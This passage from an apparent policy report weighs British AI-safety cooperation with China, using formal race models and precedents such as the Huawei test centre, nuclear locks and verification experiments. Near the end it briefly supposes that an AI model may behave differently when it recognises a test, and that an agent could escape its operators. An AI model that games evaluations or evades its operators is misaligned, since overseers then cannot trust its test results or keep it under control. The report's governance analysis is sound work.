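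More decisive races were more dangerous in most cases, because a small gain in speed was then worth a larger sacrifice of safety. Decisiveness also determined whether it was safer for states to know each other's capabilities. This knowledge leads states to compete less if they are far apart in capability, but to cut corners on safety if they are close. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

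Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its missiles quickly, and by the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, it had 40. Credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up, but one case chosen to fit a model is weak evidence for it, and the United States had other reasons to want missiles.

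Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought races were less decisive in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and they cited experts who expected human-level AI to be decades away. Progress has been much faster than those experts expected, so the paper's case for openness is probably weaker now.

In a model of a race where the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, each state spends less on safety than it would if only the winner's mattered, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. AI development is closer to this case, since the second-best developer's system can also cause a disaster.

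### How safety knowledge can encourage bolder use

Sharing safety knowledge could backfire if it leads a rival to deploy risky systems more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival deploys a system once with a 10% chance of an accident, and British advice cuts that chance to 5%. If the rival still deploys once, the risk halves. If it deploys twice, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost as high as before the advice. If it deploys three times, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, which is higher than before. If the advice instead cut the risk to 1% per deployment, the rival would have to deploy eleven times to be worse off than before. This assumes that accidents are independent and equally bad.

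*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models the incentives that affect whether a rival would deploy more often. Each of two states has knowledge of a technology at level 1, 2 or 3, and a chance α of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait or deploy any version up to its own level. Deploying the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Deploying a version one level lower is less likely to win but causes a disaster with a smaller probability, δ₁. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1.

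In one of the paper's examples, a leader at level 2 faces a laggard at level 1, with e = 0.3, α = 0.25 and δ₁ = 5%. If δ₀ is above about 20%, both can hold back, deploying cautiously only if the laggard catches up. If δ₀ is below about 17%, both immediately deploy at their limit. A safety improvement that cut δ₀ from 21% to 16% would end their restraint. On the paper's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from roughly 4% to roughly 17%. Even cutting δ₀ to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the chance of disaster slightly higher than at 21%.

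Small safety improvements are, unexpectedly, most likely to backfire between states that were being careful. Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying at their limit already, so safer technology reduces the danger without making them bolder. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can cut the danger substantially, or concentrate on making weaker systems safe enough that states prefer them.

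The effect may be smaller in practice. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of a related model, which the group built with Trager. It notes that bolder behaviour usually reduces the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it, whereas competition between AI developers can eliminate the benefit of a safety improvement. But it describes a net increase in danger as "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because that result needs restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and how the winner emerges.

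For China, then, it matters whether fear of accidents is holding anyone back. It seems to have done little to slow commercial models, since the clearest known case is Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3. Better safeguards might have shortened that delay, but there is little restraint for British advice to undermine. By contrast, Stafford and colleagues write that major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, so a method that made AI agents more reliable could remove a reason for restraint. American help with locks for Pakistan's nuclear weapons raised similar doubts. Britain could not easily keep a general method out of military hands.

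### Models in which rivals can respond

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g. When the most advanced AI is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at rate λ; below it, there is no danger. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

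If λ is constant above the threshold, firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and an all-out race cannot last when λ is above (1 − g)α. Between the two values, either can happen. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the two values are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If safety research advances at nine-tenths of their top speed (g = 0.9), the values are 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research because doing so slows their growth only slightly.

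Safety knowledge has two effects in this model. Knowledge that makes an unsafe system slightly less dangerous lowers λ and pushes the firms towards racing, which is the problem Stafford and colleagues found. Knowledge that makes more capable systems safe to build raises g and pushes the firms towards restraint. Much real research probably has both effects.

Openness also looks better when rivals can respond. If a firm can temporarily hide its latest model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can never restart development once they stop, and each fears that the other is the type that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast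 enough, stopping early becomes sensible again.

### What a country without a leading developer could supply

Britain has no leading developer to slow down, so it would influence these races from outside. It could help with verification, tests or warnings.

Verification has the strongest support in the models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed by a leading country and a follower six months behind, close to the gap that AISI measured in hacking. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't catch it in time. If the other side does, the race resumes. Cheating is no better than cooperating once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

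That chance becomes more expensive to maintain as the pause goes on. Because computing power keeps growing, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that cheated after two years would need less than 6, which would give inspectors less time to detect it. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth. If both sides also committed to the same verified safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last 31.8.

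On these figures, a country that found a way to halve the cost of inspection would add about 13 months to a pause, without giving either side better AI. But Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The model also counts only the resources spent on inspection, while governments worry at least as much about what inspectors might learn. China might prefer British inspectors to American ones, though Britain is an American ally and AISI depends on American companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of verifier affects the politics and the security risk of an agreement.

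Testing might help by showing how dangerous a technology is. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, both states hold back because they know that the accident rate is 21%. Real governments do not know this rate, and a Chinese laboratory that believed it was 16% might deploy too early. A British test that revealed the true figure could lead the laboratory to hold back. This argument goes beyond their model, in which both states know the rate, but it suggests that sharing evidence of a technology's danger may be safer than sharing a partial fix.

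Tests also show who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing this could make bitter rivals less careful. AISI, for example, has estimated how far Chinese models trail in hacking. AISI probably adds little to the danger, because developers already publish their own scores, but it could tell Beijing only whether a model had crossed a risk threshold.

A warning channel fits these models less well, because they mostly cover choices made before an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take more care when a disaster would harm them more, so a hotline that limited the damage might in theory make both sides slightly less careful. But a government seems unlikely to take a serious risk because it has a hotline. The hotline could also correct mistakes like the American belief in a Soviet missile lead.

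*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The bargain can work without perfect monitoring, and it can hold because the laggard can still rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. Only the United States has enough frontier technology to offer China such a deal, so this option is not open to Britain.

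Britain could also affect how far behind China is, but in the models, narrowing the gap can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues found that when enmity is high, a capable laggard cuts corners and the race becomes safer if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they responded to their opponents' past choices. This supports the idea of a reckless laggard, though the participants were not governments. Stafford and colleagues caution middle powers against simply concluding that they should help one side. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust. Reducing enmity never increased the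 danger in their model.

### Politics, allies and many developers

Most of these models treat a country as one player with one goal. In China, though, Z.ai wants sales, regulators want control over speech, and the foreign ministry wants influence over AI rules. In Britain, MPs could force ministers to abandon a project that looked worthwhile in the models, and a new prime minister might not keep a predecessor's promises.

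The formal models also leave out alliances. Britain would be helping the laggard while depending on the leader for early access to its AI systems, and none of the formal models includes the harm to Britain of losing that access.

There are also more than two developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 2, e = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 33% with three and 60% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting the industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Two-player models remain common, though *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. An agreement between London and Beijing would have to change what several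 competing Chinese companies do.

Open-weight models fit the theory worst. In a typical formal model, the developer decides how often to deploy a system and suffers from any disaster. Once Moonshot or Z.ai has published an AI model's weights, thousands of other people make that decision, and a criminal among them may not care about the shared risk. British safety advice could still influence whether and when a Chinese company publishes the weights, but not how often other people then use the model.

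## Earlier cases of safety cooperation between rivals

Formal models leave out most of what makes governments give up on cooperation, such as spy scandals, angry legislators and pressure from allies, all of which appear in past cases. Britain and the United States have each worked with rivals on the safety of a technology while keeping parts of it from them. The results range from a ratified treaty to a scandal that ended all contact for years.

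### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain's closest precedent for testing Chinese AI is a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers have examined Huawei's telecoms equipment since November 2010. British phone companies had been buying from Huawei for years, and officials worried that the Chinese state could use the equipment to spy or shut down networks. Huawei therefore set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and let GCHQ, and later the NCSC, direct the work.

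Huawei gave the centre its equipment and its source code. The government vetted the staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2020, to the level it requires of intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, usually after six months. In 2020 the staff wrote 30 reports: 24 on single products, five on equipment as British phone companies had installed it, and one on software quality. These details come from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The NCSC's chief executive chaired the oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

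The board's most damaging findings came in 2019, when it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). It did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Analysts had also struggled to establish binary equivalence, which means proving that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. Without that proof, a clean review of the source code gives little assurance about the software in use. By 2021 the board reported good progress on binary equivalence and other individual faults, but "no overall improvement" in quality during 2020.

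Testing gave British officials a far better picture of the risk than they could have had from outside, but ten years of it did not get Huawei to write good software. AISI might face the same problem with a Chinese developer that welcomes its findings and then releases another model with similar flaws.

Banbury also helps test the fear of capability spillover. One of the British-run centre's four official objectives was to help Huawei's researchers improve the company's software engineering and security. The board complained mainly that Huawei learned too slowly. The fault reports carried a different danger, because they gave a Chinese company information about weaknesses in equipment that British networks were using.

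Britain restricted Huawei's role throughout the testing. In January 2020 ministers decided to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35%. Huawei cooperated with the testing because it wanted to sell its equipment, and Britain used the results to help set these limits, which is probably the best feature of the arrangement.

### How American chip sanctions undid the arrangement

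The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, but this did not greatly disrupt work at the Banbury centre. The restrictions mostly covered products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many American components with its own designs. By December the centre was examining the altered products, and the NCSC thought the extra work manageable.

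On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed and that any factory in the world had made with American tools. The NCSC concluded that this damaged the British arrangement. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the list, so the rule appeared to stop Huawei from sending the centre the equipment and designs it needed to examine. While that lasted, the NCSC wrote, Britain's strategy for managing the risk was "not viable".

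The other problem would have remained even if the centre had stayed open. Huawei would have had to rebuild its products around unfamiliar chips, or recreate the chip industry's design and manufacturing tools without American technology. The NCSC expected the resulting equipment to be worse and doubted that the centre could check it. In July 2020 the government committed to removing Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*.

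The American sanctions were aimed at Huawei's chip supply, and the harm to a British safety programme seems to have been a side effect. Besides the sanctions, ministers faced pressure from Washington, which had been warning that it might share less intelligence with Britain, and from Conservative MPs, 38 of whom had rebelled over Huawei in March 2020. The NCSC's technical case was strong, and it also gave ministers a respectable reason to do what many of their own MPs already wanted.

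The centre survived. Huawei moved it into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, to take it off the American list, and in 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board still called it essential. The public now knows much less about it. The government has not published the board's annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, and it is unclear whether the board still writes one.

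### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and many versions disable themselves after a few wrong guesses. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept thousands of warheads in Europe, where an officer, an ally or a thief might try to use one.

American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because a Soviet colonel acting alone could have started a war just as easily. A Pentagon official described the idea publicly in 1962, and American experts discussed it with Soviet ones. RAND uses the case as a precedent for AI and credits earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists with making the cooperation possible.

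The locks were very well suited to cooperation between rivals, because explaining the principle behind them does not make anyone's bomb more powerful or give a country that already has thousands of weapons a new ability to attack. The two governments cooperated on the locks without slowing their race to build missiles, which continued throughout the 1960s.

The United States refused similar help to China in the 1990s and to Pakistan after 2001. It spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, including on training and detection equipment, but would not share the locks. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to ready for use if it trusted the controls more. Lawyers worried about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping a country like Pakistan to build nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might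 contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

RAND blames a lack of earlier contact for the failures with both countries. That explanation fits Pakistan better than China, because American and Chinese weapons scientists were visiting each other regularly by the mid-1990s. The risk of leaking warhead secrets is at least as good an explanation. A modern lock sits deep inside the warhead, so engineers who help to install one may learn how that warhead works or reveal how their own works. Describing the general idea to Moscow in 1962 carried much less risk.

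### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They had still not ratified the treaty in 1988, largely because American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking it and did not trust their own measurements.

American officials wanted to put a cable in a hole close to the nuclear bomb being tested. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the size of the explosion can be calculated from how fast the cable shortens. Soviet officials preferred distant earthquake sensors, which did not require foreigners at the test site.

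The Joint Verification Experiment tried both methods. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The results supported many seismologists' argument that the rock under the Soviet site made explosions there look bigger on distant instruments than they were. Much of the supposed Soviet cheating was probably measurement error. The two governments signed new inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

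The cable was a spying risk because the earliest signals from an explosion can contain information about the weapon's design. The 1990 rules let the host country fit devices to block unwanted signals, so inspectors got the figure they needed and little else.

Export restrictions continued at full strength. Six days after the Nevada test, President Reagan signed a trade law that punished Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway for selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter. The Soviet test still went ahead three weeks later. Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted arms control by then, which must partly explain why the Soviets tolerated the law.

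Earlier scientific cooperation had helped make the 1988 meetings possible. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let Americans install earthquake sensors near the Kazakh test site. Some of the weapons scientists who met in 1988 worked together again in the 1990s, when Russia needed help guarding its nuclear material.

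### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

From the mid-1990s, scientists at the American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese counterparts on how to guard and account for nuclear material and how to detect secret tests. In July 1998 they demonstrated the protective methods together at an institute in Beijing. The United States still refused to sell China weapons, as it had since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

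The programme collapsed in 1999. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of American warheads, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secret files, but never with giving anything to China. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

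The exchanges were an unlikely source of the alleged theft, because the main evidence was a Chinese document dated 1988 that described features of an American submarine warhead, and the laboratories' programme began about six years later. Experts also disputed how much China had copied and how much its own scientists had worked out. The programme ended despite these doubts, as members of Congress had little reason to distinguish a project on padlocks and inventories from the laboratories' other dealings with Chinese visitors.

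American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the same month that the Cox committee published its report, and China suspended talks on arms control. Either event alone might have ended the exchanges. Work on nuclear security resumed the next decade, and the two countries opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

This is the most worrying case for AISI. Suppose British and Chinese testers had worked together for three years on something harmless, and a newspaper then reported the theft of an unreleased American model. Even if the British testers could show that they had never had the model's files, American officials would probably suspend their access before looking at the evidence.

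### Britain and Norway's warhead work

From 2007 Britain worked with Norway on how inspectors could confirm that a country is dismantling a real warhead without looking inside it, a problem that any deep nuclear disarmament would face. Looking inside could reveal the weapon's design, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to share with states that have no nuclear weapons. A foreign inspector might also pass the design on.

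British and Norwegian scientists designed an "information barrier", a sealed instrument that measures radiation from a container. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, and their relative strengths indicate whether it is the kind used in weapons. The instrument compares the reading with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear state and British officials playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The hardest problem was trusting the measuring instrument. The host may suspect that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it, while the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged it to show a green light every time. One remedy is to design it together, build several copies, and let the inspectors choose one at random to use and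 another to take apart.

Norway is a NATO ally, so this work doesn't show whether rivals can keep cooperation and competition apart. The United States and Sweden joined a successor project in 2015, which suggests that Washington was comfortable with it. No country has used the method on a warhead under a treaty. But it is a working, largely British example of how to check a dangerous object while learning almost nothing about it. Exchanging only pass-or-fail results on AI models would follow the same principle as the green light.

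### American talks with China on AI

The United States has been attempting what Britain wants to do, with far more at stake, by holding AI safety talks with China while restricting the chips that Chinese AI depends on. The table pairs each step in the talks with the closest American measure or accusation.

| Talks | Nearest American measure or accusation |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2024: officials meet in Geneva | a week earlier: Washington withdraws some licences to sell chips to Huawei |
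| 16 November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | 2 December 2024: new controls on memory chips and about 140 companies |
| May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue | existing chip controls stay in place |
| 25–26 September 2026: agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | 8 September 2026: American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
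| 19 November 2026: understanding on military AI | 16 November 2026: tighter chip rules, including for data centres abroad |

At Geneva, Chinese officials protested about American restrictions on Chinese AI, and later that year, when the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of talks, China objected to "illegal unilateral sanctions", according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. No second round took place before Biden left office. The complaints may have contributed to that, as may the American election.

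The nuclear statement is the clearest success. It came out of a leaders' meeting rather than the dialogue, and it survived both the new chip controls and the change of president. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that it drew a clear red line. But it is only a principle. It doesn't require either government to change its forces, and neither could check whether the other had done so.

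In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing, and Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) points out that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not arriving in September. By then China's commerce ministry was describing a meeting in New York between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the vice premier He Lifeng as the first dialogue, despite the earlier meeting in Geneva.

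Bessent proposed in New York that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. A few days later the two leaders agreed to a "communication channel", which both the White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced. The dialogue may cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing left these catastrophic risks out of its account of the 2025 talks with Britain.

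Trump undercut some of this in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that hours before the meeting he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi was asking for looser chip controls. Xi got the channel but no announced relief on chips. If Beijing had been serious about making safety talks conditional on chip concessions, this was the moment to refuse the channel, and it did not.

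Evidence that the channel has done anything is harder to find. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other. A line is useful only if the person at the other end has permission to answer, and experience with other lines is discouraging. Lim and Kok (2026) recalled in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

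Bessent went further in November, telling a New York audience that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. Three days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week afterwards, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments had promised a round of the dialogue for November, but reports from Shenzhen mention only the leaders'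 meeting.

So the talks have continued without softening the restrictions. That is encouraging, but keeping the two separate has been easy so far, because neither side has had to show the other a test, admit to an accident or delay a model. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce between them expires on 10 January 2027. A collapse in trade relations would make that separation much harder to maintain than another round of chip rules would.

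Unofficial contact has been steadier. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, brought together more than 30 people to compare risk categories and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's 2025 account of the meeting. American and Chinese officials had met on AI once in those six years. The experts' work could provide a starting point if the incident channel ever needs definitions.

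Some Americans instead value the talks for what they reveal about China. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking showed Washington China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. But this gives Beijing a strong reason to send delegates who know very little.

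### What these talks leave for Britain

The United States and China, which build the most capable models, now have an agreed channel, while MI6's chief is still asking for one. Britain could easily conclude that the United States has taken over its role in AI safety cooperation with China.

A separate British line to Beijing would still be useful as a backup. In an emergency that affected only Britain, an American official might not think to ask Beijing on London's behalf, or might not want to reveal what the Americans knew. The American channel also depends heavily on two leaders getting on well, and the Geneva talks led to one meeting and then nothing for two years.

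The American talks make it easier for Britain to ask for a hotline. Washington could hardly object to a British hotline when it has agreed to its own, or to British officials discussing testing procedures in general terms when Bessent expects American officials to do the same. But this protection is limited, because the White House has already tried to make AISI wait its turn for new models and may want to keep talks with Beijing to itself.

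Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices should also interest AISI. AISI and CAISI test models together, so some of what American officials might show China could be partly British work. British ministers usually worry about Britain exposing American work, but London could fairly ask to see the list of practices before CAISI shares it, and it should.

The other gap is that the Americans and Chinese have a channel but no agreed definition of an incident. The Manchester Compact needs a duty to report incidents, which would also depend on a definition. If British officials wrote a short, usable one for the G20, with examples and a reporting deadline, Washington and Beijing could adopt it for their own channel without either having to accept the other's draft.

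Nuclear weapons offer less room for cooperation between Britain and China. Sun Chenghao wants China and the United States to encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Britain already did so in a joint commitment with the United States and France in 2022. Britain would give up nothing by joining a statement by all five countries, but Russia would have to agree to it, and it would not cover the ways AI is most likely to harm British people.

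### What kept safety work and rivalry apart

Four conditions seem to have mattered: a narrow subject, experts who already knew each other, little worth stealing, and tolerance from allies or legislators who could stop the work. The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Case | Narrow subject | Experts in contact | Little to steal | Allies and legislators tolerated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
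| Huawei centre | yes | yes | mostly | no | the testing survived, but the policy built on it did not |
| Nuclear locks, Soviet Union | yes | some | yes | yes | held |
| Nuclear locks, Pakistan | yes | little | no | doubtful | Washington refused |
| Joint Verification Experiment | yes | yes | yes, with signal blocking | yes | led to a treaty in force |
| Laboratory exchanges with China | fairly | yes | no | no | collapsed in 1999 |
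| Britain and Norway | yes | yes | yes, behind a barrier | yes | continued with more countries |
| American-Chinese AI talks | not yet | yes, unofficially | yes, so far | yes | holding, with few results |

Contact between experts helps but isn't enough to sustain a project. The laboratory scientists knew each other well in 1999, and the engineers in Banbury had ten years of practice. Both arrangements broke down because people outside the work made decisions with other concerns in mind.

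Britain should therefore worry most about tolerance, the condition it controls least. Banbury depended on an American licensing rule, and AISI depends on American models. British officials could lower the risk by telling Washington in advance what they plan to discuss with China, and by choosing subjects so harmless that a hostile congressman would struggle to make a scandal of them. Even that might not be enough, since guarding plutonium was also a harmless subject and that did not protect the work.

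How much there is to steal depends partly on how a project is designed. The Norwegian instrument revealed almost none of a warhead's secrets, and the Soviet Union and the United States revealed similarly little when they cooperated on a nuclear explosion. Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, and projects that rivals quietly dropped early have left less of a record than those that went ahead.

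### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments owned the warheads and could order their scientists to cooperate or stop, whereas companies own the AI models. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the lack of private-sector involvement is a weakness of the American-Chinese alert system. The same lack would weaken a British system. Huawei was also a company, but it needed British customers, so Britain could offer it market access in return for its source code. Britain cannot make Moonshot the same offer, because Moonshot gives Kimi K3's weights away. AISI also had a week with the model, while Banbury had ten years with Huawei.

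A kiloton also meant the same thing at the American nuclear test site in Nevada and the Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Britain and China could build a sealed instrument that showed a green light for a safe model, but they would first have to agree on what it should measure.

Nuclear safety work usually did not help anyone build a better bomb, and a thief who stole a warhead's lock would still need a warhead. In AI, a good test of a model's hacking ability can also help to train a model that hacks better, and thousands of people can run a copied model. The nuclear cases therefore support cooperation on procedures and notification much more strongly than they support joint tests of dangerous capabilities.

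Officials negotiating over AI also have less time. The treaty that the Joint Verification Experiment rescued took 16 years from signature to entry into force. The AI models under discussion would be obsolete long before such a period ended, so an agreement has to cover whatever systems come next rather than one particular kind.

Notification is the form of cooperation least affected by these differences. In 1971, during the arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They did this without showing each other any weapons. Britain and China would lack one advantage they had, which is that a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI agent that has escaped its operators may look exactly like a Chinese state hacker, and an official in Beijing might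 not know which it was either.
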